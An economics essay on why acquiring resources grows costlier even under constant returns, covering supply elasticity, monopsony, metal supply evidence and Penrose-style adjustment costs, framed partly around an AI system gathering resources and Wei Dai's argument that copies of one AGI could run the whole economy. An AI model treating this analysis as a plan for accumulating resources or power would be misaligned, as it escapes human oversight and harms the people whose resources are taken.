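# Rising costs of acquiring resources and constant returns to using them

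## Doubling the inputs and paying for them

In economics, returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer multiplies all of its inputs by the same number. Returns are constant if doubling the inputs doubles the output, increasing if it more than doubles the output, and decreasing if it less than doubles it. Returns to scale don't measure what the inputs cost to obtain. A producer can keep turning inputs into output equally well and still find growth increasingly expensive, because each further batch of inputs costs more than the last. The same is true of a government or an AI system that is gathering resources. For example, whether a piece of software can run in a thousand identical copies is a separate question from how hard it would be to acquire the machines for the thousandth copy.

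Suppose a company owns a data centre with 10,000 chips, a power supply, a building and a staff of fifty, and builds an exact duplicate. The first centre cost $500 million, but the second costs $650 million because the chipmaker charges more for the next order, the utility has to build a new power line, and the technicians willing to relocate for little money have already done so. The second centre does exactly as much computing as the first, so the company has doubled its output for 2.3 times the original cost.

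The things that go into the centre, in their fixed proportions, make up an input bundle. Call it x. A production function, F, gives the most output that anyone can get from a given bundle, and constant returns to scale mean that

F(kx) = kF(x)

for any positive number k. A standard example with two inputs, labour L and capital K, is F = AL^aK^(1−a), where A is a positive constant and a lies between 0 and 1. Multiply both inputs by k and the factor k^a · k^(1−a), which is just k, comes out in front.

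The argument here assumes constant returns, which is contestable. Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, argues that economists are wrong to treat scale effects as exceptions, since geometry alone produces them everywhere. For example, doubling the sides of a cubic tank multiplies its volume by eight but its wall area by only four. He also points out that copying a plant shows less than textbooks suppose, because it establishes constant returns only for whole-number multiples of that plant's own mix of inputs. For a duplicated data centre, though, the assumption only has to hold for such multiples.

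Acquisition cost is everything the owner gives up or risks to obtain and keep a bundle. It is mostly money, but it also includes effort, concessions and the danger of losing what the owner already has. In the simplest case it is only money, paid at fixed prices. If w is the list of input prices, k bundles cost k(w·x) and yield kF(x), so each unit of output costs w·x/F(x) however large k becomes. Jehle (2000), in *On the Geometry of Constant Returns*, proves the stronger result that, with fixed input prices, Q units cost exactly Q times as much as the first unit even when the producer can choose the cheapest combination of inputs at every scale. If input prices instead rise as the owner buys more, the cost per unit becomes w(k)·x/F(x), which rises with k even though F is unchanged. In the example, it rises from $500 million per centre to an average of $575 million.

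Assuming that inputs are always used in fixed proportions somewhat overstates how much costs rise. If electricity becomes more expensive, an owner can buy more efficient chips and use less of it. Doubling output therefore costs at most as much as a second identical bundle of inputs, and perhaps much less.

### If the second bundle came free

A simple test distinguishes the two kinds of limit: would output double if the owner received a second complete, working bundle of inputs for free? If so, the limit is in acquiring inputs. Otherwise, the problem is in production, and cheaper inputs won't fix it. The data centre easily passes this test, but other cases are harder to judge.

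Coordination problems inside a large organisation can cause decreasing returns. Suppose an organisation with a staff of fifty is given another fifty people for free, and the hundred together get less than twice as much done because they spend so much time in meetings. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while a hundred form 4,950. The extra people were free, so the shortfall can't be due to the price of inputs. It arises in production, which makes it a case of decreasing returns in the ordinary sense.

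*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) considers whether coordination costs would limit an advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of work people do.) Many industries already reward size, for instance through network effects or by spreading fixed costs over more output. Companies nevertheless stop growing because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. Dai attributes most of those costs to differences in what people want. Managers have to monitor workers who would rather be doing something else, and colleagues hold back information that would weaken their own position. Dai argues that a company staffed by AGIs that all share its chief executive's aims would avoid nearly all of these costs and could grow far larger. Considering only efficiency, he sees no reason why copies of a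 single AGI should not run the whole economy.

In the comments below the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that communication takes effort even among people who share aims. His own trouble in large companies had been that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Wei Dai answered that a firm of like-minded workers could split into divisions that each run as a separate company, under a head office that steps in only when joint action is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the larger problem. Dai remained a little unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly, and Dai could not find where Hanson had said what the other obstacles were.

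Nobody in that exchange had measurements, and the existing ones do not help much. The encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale* calls the evidence on whether very large firms suffer diseconomies inconclusive, so the diseconomies that Dai expects AGI to remove may be smaller than the argument presumes. More importantly, even if Dai is entirely right and the company of loyal copies passes the free-bundle test, perhaps with output to spare, it still has to get the second bundle from somebody. Only one item on Dai's list concerns acquiring inputs. When two monopolies merge, they can stop overcharging each other, and a supplier's overcharge is part of what a buyer pays for its inputs. The other items concern how a company uses inputs it already has.

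Protection is harder to classify. If a second data centre needs only as much protection as the first, protection is just another input that doubles with the rest. But larger holdings may attract more thieves and more determined rivals, so that protecting two centres takes more than twice the effort of protecting one. The owner then has to divert part of the gift to defence, and output less than doubles even though the machines work as well as ever. This shortfall can look like diminishing returns in production, but it belongs to acquisition cost, which includes the cost of keeping resources. The test therefore has to assume that the gift is free to hold as well as to receive.

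Suppose the second centre arrives and output rises by only 41 per cent, because both centres share one grid connection. The list of inputs left the connection out, so the gift did not double it. In the production function above, with a set to one half, doubling one input while holding the other fixed multiplies output by the square root of two. Jehle shows that the pattern is general. Under constant returns, with the usual assumption that inputs are imperfect substitutes, adding more of one input to a fixed amount of the other always brings smaller and smaller gains. If the grid connection is added to the list and doubled too, constant returns are restored. The limit remains, but it is now correctly attributed to the difficulty of getting a second connection.

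This move is easy to abuse, because any failure of output to double can be blamed on a hidden input, which makes constant returns true by definition. A reasonable safeguard is to name the missing input and say what obtaining another one would involve. A grid connection passes this test, but management is a harder case. *Economies of Scale* reports that some theorists have treated management as a "fixed factor" that cannot grow past a certain size without becoming less efficient. If a second manager would do as well as the first, the problem is hiring one. But if two managers are inevitably worse than one because they have to agree with each other, the problem is again coordination, which counts as a problem with production.

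### Dearer inputs and crowded roads

Economists have had terms for much of this since 1931, when Jacob Viner published "Cost Curves and Supply Curves". Viner asked why costs might rise as a whole industry expands. He set aside the idea that individual plants become unwieldy, because an industry can always add more plants of the same size. Dai gave Shah a similar reply almost ninety years later. Viner divided the remaining causes, which lie outside the single firm, into technological diseconomies, where each unit of output comes to require more inputs, and pecuniary diseconomies, where inputs become more expensive because the industry is buying more of them.

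Opocher and Steedman (2006), in *The Industry Supply Curve*, put the distinction into one line. Let a(Q) be the list of input quantities per unit of output when the industry produces Q, and w(Q) the list of input prices. The cost of a unit is then

p = w(Q)·a(Q)

and as Q grows, p can change through w, which is the pecuniary effect, or through a, which is the technological one. Say a unit of computing takes two units of chips at $100 and one of electricity at $50, for a total of $250. If expansion drives chips up to $130, the unit costs $310 and the recipe is untouched. If prices stay put but crowded machine halls need a fifth more electricity for cooling, the unit costs $260, and the recipe has got worse.

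Viner thought technological diseconomies were hard to illustrate. Gehrke (2019) recounts his best case in *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*, an industry that does its own trucking and congests the roads as it grows. Viner considered pecuniary diseconomies to be of "indisputable practical importance", and in a 1950 note he concluded that every industry tends to face rising input prices when it expands relative to the economy around it. He reasoned that if the economy's inputs are in fixed supply, a growing cloth industry can get more of them only from shrinking industries, which will not release labour, land and machinery in the proportions that cloth-making needs. The inputs that cloth uses heavily then become scarce and their prices rise. Opocher and Steedman caution that this reasoning is clear for the price of cloth relative to other goods, but that whether a price rises "in money"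 depends on what it is measured against. They say nobody had shown that the choice of measure makes no difference.

By the time Viner wrote, Piero Sraffa had attacked the kind of diagram in which such claims usually appear, in an Italian article of 1925 and a shorter English one of 1926. The usual supply curve describes one industry and assumes that the rest of the economy doesn't change. Sraffa objected that rising costs are rarely compatible with that assumption. Gehrke explains the objection with apples and pears. If both grow on the same kind of land, a larger apple harvest raises the rent for pear growers too, which violates the assumption. If apples are one of a great many crops sharing the land, a modest increase in apples barely raises the rent, so costs barely rise. The diagram works only when a single industry uses all of some input. For all other cases, Sraffa recommended assuming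 constant costs as a first approximation.

As far as Gehrke can find, Viner never answered this objection. For a large agent acquiring resources, it limits the use of an acquisition cost curve more than it refutes it. A small buyer can take prices as given, but a buyer big enough to raise the price of electricity raises it for steelworks and households too, and they will react by using less, building power stations or complaining to the government. A curve that assumes everyone else carries on as before is therefore reliable for modest increases in resources, and less reliable the larger the increase.

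### Is the difference only bookkeeping?

Suppose copper becomes more expensive because miners have to dig poorer ore. The mine needs more labour and fuel for every tonne, which is a technological change, but the chipmaker and the data centre face only a higher price. Lipsey points out that a real cause upstream can become a purely pecuniary one for producers downstream, because production passes through many separate firms. If one company owned everything from the mine to the data centre, the poorer ore would appear in its accounts as decreasing returns, so perhaps rising acquisition costs are just the result of production problems at other firms.

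This objection is partly right. Where the line falls depends on whose accounts one is reading, and an agent that takes over its suppliers has to redraw it. But some price rises have no physical cause. In Lipsey's example, an assembly firm grows powerful enough to squeeze its parts suppliers, which shifts profit from them to itself while the economy uses exactly the same resources as before. A powerful supplier can do the same in reverse by raising its prices. Where there is a physical cause, diminishing returns upstream can result from someone being unable to acquire more of an input. The miner could double output at the same unit cost, given a second deposit as good as the first. Sraffa made this point about farming, where farmers have to put more labour into the same field because no more land is available.

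The two limits also call for different remedies. Finding new suppliers, using substitutes or simply waiting may bring an input's price back down, but none of these helps an organisation whose output per bundle of inputs falls as it adds more bundles.

### Who receives the higher price

When an input becomes more expensive, not all of the buyer's added cost is a cost to society as a whole. Stockfisch's *External Economies And Diseconomies* describes an industry that employs 100,000 workers at $10.00 each, and each worker makes one unit. To make 1,000 more units, the industry must attract 1,000 more workers by raising everyone's wage to $10.50. The wage bill rises from $1,000,000 to $1,060,500, so each additional unit costs the industry $60.50.

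Only $10.50 of that reflects a real loss, the output the new worker could have produced in another industry. The other $50 comes from paying each of the 100,000 existing workers fifty cents more, spread over the 1,000 new units. This is a transfer to those workers and uses up no resources. A. C. Pigou, the Cambridge economist who founded this branch of the subject, had suggested taxing industries with rising costs because he thought they expand too far. Frank Knight and Dennis Robertson showed in 1924 that Pigou had mistaken the transfer for a social cost. *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?* (Medema, 2020) notes that Howard Ellis and William Fellner later called effects such as smoke and congestion the only "genuine" external diseconomies.

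Most of the $60.50 is a transfer from the buyer to the sellers, so it cancels out for the economy as a whole. But a single buyer large enough to be the industry pays the full amount and will weigh all of it when deciding whether to grow. The transfer also makes the sellers richer, so unlike people stuck behind the buyer's lorries, they have a reason to welcome its expansion.

### What more output is worth

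Even an agent with constant returns and cheap inputs may stop growing because it has no use for more output. We therefore need a third curve, alongside those for production and acquisition, that shows how much the agent values its output. A hospital that needs computing to read its scans gains a great deal from one data centre and almost nothing from a third. For a business, the curve usually flattens because it must cut prices to sell more. The curve can also bend upwards. Lipsey describes a telephone company that connects every customer at the same cost, while each new connection is worth more than the last because there are more people to call.

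Suppose three agents run data centres that each produce one unit of output, so doubling the centres doubles the output. The first agent values every unit at 12, and k centres cost it k² in total. Its sixth centre costs 11 and its seventh would cost 13, so it stops at six. The second can buy any number of centres at 3 each, but it values k units at only 24√k in total. Its sixteenth centre adds slightly more than 3 in value and its seventeenth would add slightly less, so it stops at sixteen. The third values every unit at 12 and pays 3 for every centre, so it gains 9 from each one and has no stopping point.

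The first two agents have both stopped adding centres. Their size alone would not show why, but offering each of them one more centre for free would. The extra centre is worth 12 to the agent with six, as much as its first one was. It is worth a little under 3 to the agent with sixteen, and the next would be worth less.

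## How a large buyer moves the prices of its inputs

How far a buyer drives up prices depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the quantity on offer rises when the price rises by one per cent. If a one per cent higher price brings out five per cent more, the elasticity is 5 and the supply curve is nearly flat. If it brings out only half a per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and the curve is steep. Call the elasticity e, and suppose that it is the same at every quantity and that a single buyer takes everything on offer. When the buyer takes q bundles, the price of each is

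w = a·q^(1/e)

where a is the price when q is one. Every seller receives the same price, so the total outlay is

w·q = a·q^(1+1/e)

The marginal outlay, the extra spending that one more bundle causes, is the slope of this total, or (1 + 1/e)·w. The buyer pays w for the new bundle and another w/e because all the other bundles now cost slightly more. In Stockfisch's industry, one per cent more workers required five per cent higher wages, so the elasticity was 0.2. The formula therefore gives six times the $10 wage, or $60, which is close to the actual $60.50.

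At an elasticity of 1, buying twice as many bundles costs four times as much. At an elasticity of 2 it costs 2.83 times as much, and at 5 it costs 2.3 times as much, as it did for the owner of the two data centres.

By the same formula, a budget of B buys (B/a)^(e/(1+e)) bundles, so at an elasticity of 2, doubling the budget buys only 1.59 times as many. Under constant returns, each added bundle produces as much as the first, so output rises by the same factor. Someone who saw only the spending and the output would think that returns were diminishing.

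Applying a standard cost formula to a large buyer can make constant returns look like decreasing returns. Kariel and Savagar (2024), in *Rising Marginal Costs, Rising Prices?*, describe returns to scale by a number ν, such that multiplying all inputs by c multiplies output by c^ν. Assuming that no firm can influence the prices of its inputs, they show that cost grows as output to the power 1/ν. A large buyer with constant returns and an input supply elasticity of 2 has costs that grow as output to the power 1.5, so applying the formula to its accounts would give a ν of 0.67 instead of the true value of 1. Kariel and Savagar avoid this problem by estimating ν from inputs and output after adjusting both for price changes. Their estimates are 0.996 for British utilities and 1.002 for makers of chemicals, metals and machinery.

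American research funding faces a steep supply curve, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* finds that a significant fraction of any increase in government funding therefore goes to higher wages, so the amount of research grows by a smaller percentage than the funding.

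### A bundle of several inputs

The inputs in a bundle usually have different supply curves. If a buyer takes one per cent more bundles, the price of each input rises by one per cent divided by that input's elasticity. Each of these increases affects the price of the bundle in proportion to the input's share of the cost. Writing c for cost shares, the bundle's price rises by

c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + c₃/e₃ + …

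per cent. Suppose chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre and have an elasticity of 3, power makes up 10 per cent and has an elasticity of 0.5, and everything else is available at a fixed price. Chips contribute 0.6/3 = 0.2, power contributes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the rest contributes nothing. The total is 0.4, so the bundle behaves like a single input with an elasticity of 2.5. Although power is by far the scarcest input, it adds no more to the bundle's price than chips do, because the buyer spends so little on it.

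Every time the buyer doubles its use of power, the price of power quadruples, so power takes up a growing share of the budget. The figures below are for a fixed recipe and a first bundle that costs 100.

| Bundles | Total outlay | Chips' share of cost | Power's share of cost | Rise in bundle price for 1% more bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 10% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 291 | 52% | 27% | 0.72% |
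| 4 | 1,141 | 33% | 56% | 1.23% |
| 8 | 6,320 | 15% | 81% | 1.67% |

The last column approaches 2 per cent, the figure for power alone. A buyer that relied on the first row would badly underestimate the cost of growing eightfold.

A fixed recipe is the worst case, however. If the buyer can substitute between inputs as freely as in the production function AL^aK^(1−a), extended to three inputs, it spends least by keeping each input's share of spending constant. The figure of 0.4 then holds at every scale, and each doubling of output multiplies the outlay by 2^1.4, or 2.64. Eight times the output costs about 18 times as much, compared with 63 times under the fixed recipe. For the first doubling, the buyer buys only 38 per cent more power and makes up the difference with the other inputs. Real data centres presumably fall between these cases, since more efficient chips can save electricity but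 can't replace it.

### One buyer among many

Most buyers take only part of the supply of what they buy, so each faces a residual supply, which is what is left at each price after all the other buyers have taken theirs. A higher price increases the residual supply because sellers offer more and the other buyers take less. Blair and Harrison (1991) use this idea in *Antitrust Policy and Monopsony* to analyse a dominant buyer surrounded by small competitors.

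Let S be the total supply, with elasticity e, and let D be the amount that the other buyers take, which falls by n per cent when the price rises by one per cent. The buyer gets q = S − D. If the price rises by one per cent, S grows by e per cent of itself and D shrinks by n per cent of itself, so q grows by (eS + nD)/100. Dividing by q, and writing s for the buyer's market share q/S, gives the elasticity of residual supply:

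e/s + n(1−s)/s

In *Buyer Power*, Stucke gives the reciprocal of this expression as Blair and Harrison's "Buying Power Index", which measures how far a buyer can move the price away from its competitive level.

Suppose e and n are both 0.5, so that the market price responds strongly to changes in quantity. A buyer with one per cent of the market faces a residual supply elasticity of 99.5, and its marginal outlay is only one per cent above the price. The elasticity falls to 9.5 for a buyer with a tenth of the market and to 1.5 for a buyer with half. A buyer with the entire market faces an elasticity of 0.5, and each additional unit costs it three times the price.

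The buyer's share of the market also changes as it grows. In this market, doubling its purchases raises the price by about one per cent if the buyer starts with one per cent of the market, and by 33 per cent if it starts with a quarter. In the second case, about three-fifths of the extra amount it buys is new production, and the other two-fifths comes from buyers who can no longer afford as much. Sraffa's objection begins to matter at this size, because the buyer's growth clearly affects the rest of the economy.

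It can be hard to decide which market the share refers to. In a 1986 case that Blair and Harrison discuss, an American court considered a merger between companies that bought and milled Californian rice. The companies were small compared with the world rice trade, but the growers couldn't easily switch to other crops, and shipping unmilled rice elsewhere was too expensive. The court therefore treated California as a separate market and ruled against the merger. Similarly, a data centre that uses a negligible fraction of the world's electricity may take a large part of what its local grid can deliver.

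A buyer with a large share of purchases, s, doesn't always face a steep supply curve, because e/s remains large if the elasticity of supply, e, is large enough. In *Buying power in UK retail chains*, Asche, Nøstbakken and Tveterås (2006) tested whether Britain's biggest supermarket chains could influence the prices they paid for salmon, cod and shrimp. They found no evidence that the chains could, even though four chains had a combined market share of 71 per cent in 1999 and supermarkets made more than 87 per cent of retail seafood sales. If suppliers can produce more at the same unit cost, even a sole buyer can expand without paying a higher price. Asche and colleagues add that retailers sometimes use certification schemes to limit the number of suppliers. This may strengthen a chain's bargaining position, but it also makes the supply curve steeper.

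### Monopsony

A market with only one buyer is called a monopsony. The word first appeared in print in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) by the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. Thornton (2004), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Robinson credited the word to a classicist, B. L. Hallward, and that the Greek verb behind it referred to buying fish.

A monopsonist stops buying when its marginal outlay, not the price, reaches what another unit is worth to it. For the agent that paid k² for k data centres worth 12 each, the price per centre was k and the marginal outlay was 2k, so it stopped at six and gained 36. Many small buyers with the same valuation, each taking the price as given, would have kept buying until the price reached 12, at twelve centres in total. They would have paid 144 for centres worth 144 and gained nothing. A large organisation that lets its divisions buy independently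 risks the same outcome.

When the sellers are workers, Robinson called the gap between what they contribute and what they earn exploitation. Boal and Ransom explain in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* that a profit-maximising employer sets this gap at 1/e of the wage, where e is the elasticity of labour supply to that employer. At an elasticity of 5, the last worker's contribution is worth 20 per cent more than the wage.

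A monopsonist can lower the price of an input by buying less, which is why economists usually discuss monopsony as a form of power. It can do so only because the supply curve slopes upwards, and the same slope makes expansion expensive. Low input prices are therefore a poor sign that a buyer can expand cheaply. Blair and Harrison give the example of a textile mill in an isolated town in North Carolina. The mill pays less than it would if it had to compete for workers, but hiring one more worker adds more than that worker's wage to its costs, so it employs fewer people and produces less than a mill in a competitive labour market.

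### How steep supply is in practice

Metals provide some of the best evidence because the records go back a long way. *Energy Transition Metals* (Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer, 2022) uses annual data starting as early as 1879 to separate price rises caused by demand for a particular metal from those caused by strikes, new mines or the general business cycle, and then measures how output responded. The last two columns below apply the formula for total outlay to the paper's elasticities, for a hypothetical buyer that takes the metal's entire supply and wants twice as much.

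| Metal | Elasticity, same year | Elasticity, after 20 years | Cost of doubling, same year | Cost of doubling, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 | 11 times | 4.5 times |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 | 5.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 | 16 times | 4.5 times |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |

These multiples are rough, because a doubling is much larger than the 10 per cent price rise for which Boer and colleagues report responses. They matter only to a buyer that dominates the market. A buyer of one per cent of the world's copper faces a residual supply elasticity of at least 40, even within a year.

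The multiples also leave out growth that would have happened anyway. In one of the study's scenarios, metal consumption roughly follows its historical trend until 2040, and inflation-adjusted prices stay near their 2020 average. In another, the world moves quickly towards net-zero emissions and copper consumption doubles, but the price of copper rises by only a third. The elasticity of 0.86 alone would imply a rise of about 124 per cent. The rise is probably smaller because the supply curve moves outwards over the years, so only demand above the trend pushes the price up. Buying in a hurry adds a cost that is separate from the slope of the curve.

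Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the price elasticity of critical mineral supply*, studied 318 individual mines in 43 countries instead of world totals. A one per cent price rise increased a mine's output by about half a per cent over the following five years. The response was weaker near conflict zones, in markets where a few mines dominate production, and for by-products, whose output depends more on the price of the mine's main mineral than on their own price. A buyer that offers more for a by-product may therefore get little extra supply.

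The evidence on machinery is disputed. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10 per cent tax credit for American firms buying equipment raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 per cent, and estimated the short-run supply elasticity at around 1. The effect was largest where manufacturers had long order backlogs and little competition from imports. *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) argues that the tax incentives coincided with changes in manufacturers' own costs, and finds no link between incentives and prices after accounting for those costs. If this is right, supply was more elastic than Goolsbee estimated. His finding about imports does fit the residual supply formula, since American buyers are a smaller share of a world market than of a national one.

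Estimates of how much an employer must raise wages to hire more workers depend heavily on the method. Boal and Ransom report an estimate that a hospital cutting wages by one per cent would lose 1.3 per cent of its nurses immediately and 4 per cent within three years. They also cite evidence that a firm with one per cent more workers pays only 0.01 to 0.03 per cent more for the same work, which implies that the elasticity of labour supply to the firm is between 33 and 100. If an employer doubled its staff, its wage bill would be 3.4 times as large with an elasticity of 1.3, but barely more than twice as large with an elasticity of 33.

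Sokolova and Sorensen (2021), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found the same discrepancy. Studies that measure how employment responds to wages get lower elasticities than those that measure how wages vary with employment and then invert the result. Sokolova and Sorensen suggest that labour market institutions may prevent employers from using much of the wage-setting power that the lower elasticities imply. That would explain why wages vary so little with a firm's size, but it would still be unclear which elasticity an employer should use when planning a very large expansion.

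The evidence for monopsony is weak in its textbook case, the mining town with one employer, and much stronger in professional baseball. Boal and Ransom report that coal companies in early twentieth-century West Virginia lost at least two per cent of their workers within a year for each one per cent cut in wages, and most of their workers in the long run. In baseball, a standard contract clause tied each player to one team until 1976, and players earned less than half of what they contributed. Salaries rose quickly whenever a rival league appeared, and usually fell by about half when the dominant league bought out or absorbed the rival.

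### Ways of paying less

A large buyer can often get a bulk discount. A big order spreads the supplier's costs of negotiating and setting up production over more units, and the supplier may also fear losing an important customer. That fear gives the buyer bargaining power, which the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* distinguishes from monopsony power, which a buyer has over many small sellers who take the price as given. Asche and colleagues point out that bargaining has a limit, because suppliers leave the business if they can't cover their costs in the long run. A discount that takes the same percentage off every order lowers *a* in the formula for the price but doesn't change *e*, so doubling the quantity bought still multiplies the total cost by the same factor.

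If the buyer knows the least that each seller would accept, it can pay each one that amount. Stucke mentions this price discrimination as a reason why a monopsony need not reduce output. For a given quantity, the buyer's total outlay falls to e/(1+e) of what it would pay at a uniform price. In the data centre example, where e is 1, six centres cost 18 instead of 36. More importantly, buying another centre no longer raises the price of the earlier ones, so the agent goes on to buy twelve. Doubling the number of centres still costs four times as much, because the agent has to turn to sellers with increasingly high minimum prices. The agent also needs information that sellers have good reason to hide, and sellers who find out who is buying may be able to discriminate against it instead.

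Universities do something similar without knowing exactly how little each professor would accept. According to Boal and Ransom, universities have to compete for new professors but can pay existing ones less because moving is costly. One study found that long-serving professors earned roughly 5 to 15 per cent less than otherwise similar colleagues, though not all of that gap came from the university's power over wages.

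Long contracts protect a buyer from paying more for what it already uses. An agent that has fixed the price of six centres at 6 each can add a seventh for 7, whereas without the contract the seventh would add 13 to its total cost. Equipment the agent owns outright gives the same protection, which is why the first data centre stayed at $500 million when the second cost $650 million. Wages, rent and electricity bills are more exposed to price rises, and when a contract ends the supplier can ask for the current price.

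A large buyer can also use contracts to keep an input from its rivals, but the law may limit this. Blair and Harrison describe a producer of cinema advertisements that bought screen time on the condition that the cinemas sold none to its competitors. The US Supreme Court upheld an order limiting how long such contracts could last.

The buyer can also take over its suppliers. Blair and Harrison show that a monopsonist has a strong incentive to do this, because it can then base its decisions on the cost of producing an input instead of on how buying more would affect the price. Suppose the suppliers' cost of producing the kth data centre is k. At six centres the agent pays them 36, of which 18 covers their costs and 18 is profit. Once it owns them, it expands to twelve centres, which cost 72 to produce and are worth 144. Its gain rises from 36 to 72, before counting the price of the takeover.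 Half of the increase is the suppliers' old profit, and the other half comes from the six additional centres. Any takeover price between 18 and 36 would therefore leave both sides better off.

The twelfth centre still costs 12 to produce, because the takeover doesn't make ore richer or sites easier to find. If the suppliers' costs rise because their purchases drive up the price of copper or skilled labour, the agent is now the large buyer in those markets.

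## The price of growing quickly, and the AI build-out of 2025 and 2026

By Boer and colleagues' estimates, a sole buyer of copper pays more than twice as much to double its purchases within a year as it would over twenty years. The difference is an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding quickly. Adjustment costs come partly from suppliers, who need time to open mines and build factories. They also come from within the buyer's organisation, and this part would remain even if suppliers sold any amount at a fixed price. Staff who install new machines and train new employees have less time for their ordinary work.

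An agent that faces only adjustment costs can become as large as it likes if it grows slowly enough. But if the supply curve stays steep in the long run, a larger agent pays higher prices however slowly it grew. The two costs are hard to tell apart in practice, because most organisations that are becoming large are also trying to grow quickly.

### How many newcomers a company can absorb

The economist Edith Penrose explained the internal part of the cost in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She developed her ideas partly by watching managers at work. According to Langlois's *Edith Penrose* (2024), she spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, a chemical manufacturer.

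*50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (Mahoney, 2009) summarises Penrose's argument. A company can hire capable people, but it can't hire people who have already worked together in that company. New managers can only get this experience on the job, and they take up existing managers' time while they learn. Established managers have to plan the expansion, and the company needs them "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct" the new ones. The number of experienced managers this year therefore limits how many newcomers the company can absorb, and a company that exceeds the limit becomes less efficient. Once the newcomers have settled in, they and the managers who taught them have time for the next expansion.

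Suppose a company has 20 managers. Running the business takes half of their time, and training one newcomer takes half of one manager's time for a year. The company can add 20 managers this year and 40 next year, but it can't add all 60 now. Under the same conditions, a company with 2,000 managers can add 2,000 this year. Both companies can grow by at most 100 per cent a year, but the argument puts no limit on their eventual size. Economists later named this limit on the rate of growth the Penrose effect.

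The free-bundle test helps to show that Penrose's limit comes from acquiring resources, not from production. If the company received a free second team that already knew the business and had worked together for years, its output would double. Twenty talented strangers would not double it, even if they were free, because they lack that shared experience, which takes time to build. The coordination problem of the hundred people in meetings is different because it remains however long they have known each other.

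Penrose's argument also assumes that experience cannot be copied. A company staffed by copies of one trained AI, as Dai imagined, would still have to wait for buildings and machines, but hardly at all for experienced managers.

### A formula for haste

Viner and earlier economists usually treated capital as fixed in the short run and freely adjustable in the long run, without explaining why. *Adjustment Costs and the Theory of Supply* (Lucas, 1967) treated slow adjustment as the firm's own choice. The firm can change its capital at any time, but it prefers to do so gradually because fast changes are expensive.

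A simple version of the idea needs only two quantities. Let K be the capital that a firm already has and I the capital it adds this year, both valued at the purchase price. The total cost of the addition is

I + I²/K

The first term is the purchase price and the second is the adjustment cost. A firm with capital of 100 that grows by 10 per cent pays 10 + 1 = 11. If it grows by 50 per cent it pays 50 + 25 = 75, and if it doubles it pays 100 + 100 = 200. The adjustment cost as a share of the purchase price is I/K, which is the growth rate, so it is 10, 50 and 100 per cent in the three cases. A real firm would have a different coefficient on the second term, depending on how much growth disrupts it.

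Growing quickly is expensive because of the square in the adjustment cost. If the adjustment cost were a fifth of the purchase price, a firm would pay the same for doubling at once as for doubling over ten years. If every expansion instead required closing the factory for a month, expanding all at once would be cheapest. With the square, spreading the expansion out saves money. Adding 50 this year and 50 next year costs about 142, compared with 200 for adding 100 immediately.

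Because K is in the denominator, a firm with capital of 1,000 can add 500 at the same 50 per cent premium that a firm with capital of 100 pays to add 50. The formula limits the growth rate but not the final size. If a firm grows at a steady rate g, every unit it buys carries the premium g, so reaching any size costs 1 + g times the purchase price of the added capital. The table applies this to a firm that grows from one unit of capital to sixteen by adding fifteen units with a total purchase price of 15.

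| Years taken | Growth per year | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500% | 240 |
| 2 | 300% | 60 |
| 4 | 100% | 30 |
| 8 | 41% | 21.2 |
| 16 | 19% | 17.8 |
| 32 | 9% | 16.4 |

The firm saves 180 by taking two years instead of one, but less than 2 by taking thirty-two years instead of sixteen. By contrast, with a supply elasticity of 1, sixteen bundles cost 256 times as much as one bundle, however quickly the firm acquires them.

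Growing fastest early costs a firm slightly less than growing at a steady rate, because the same percentage growth costs more when the firm is larger. A firm with two years to grow from one unit to sixteen pays 60 if it quadruples each year, but about 55 if it grows to five units in the first year and to sixteen in the second.

Luttmer (2007) uses a similar assumption to explain the sizes of firms. In his model, a firm is a collection of copies of an original blueprint, and trying to copy a blueprint faster brings decreasing returns. If good blueprints lead to more good ones, firms grow at a constant average rate. Despite the decreasing returns to faster copying, the model produces the pattern in the data, where a few firms are far larger than the rest, as long as the number of blueprints in the economy keeps rising.

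When the delay is at the suppliers, K in the formula should be the suppliers' capital, because they are the ones who have to expand. Suppose the chip industry has a capacity of 1,000 and other customers keep buying what they bought before. If a customer that uses 10 wants to double, the industry needs to grow by only 1 per cent, so the premium is negligible. If a customer that uses 500 wants to double, the industry needs to grow by 50 per cent, and the customer pays a premium of 50 per cent. As a customer comes to dominate an industry, it can no longer grow much faster than the industry does, but it still has no fixed maximum size because the suppliers can keep growing.

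### How fast a firm should grow

A firm that knows its adjustment costs still has to decide how much haste is worth paying for. Under the formula, the last unit it adds costs 1 + 2I/K, counting the extra disruption that this unit causes to the rest of the expansion. The firm should keep adding until this equals the value of a unit of capital once it is installed and working. Call that value q. The best growth rate is then

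I/K = (q − 1)/2

A firm shouldn't grow if its installed capital is worth just its purchase price. If the capital is worth 20 per cent more than it cost, the firm should grow by 10 per cent a year, and if it is worth three times its cost, the firm should double in a year.

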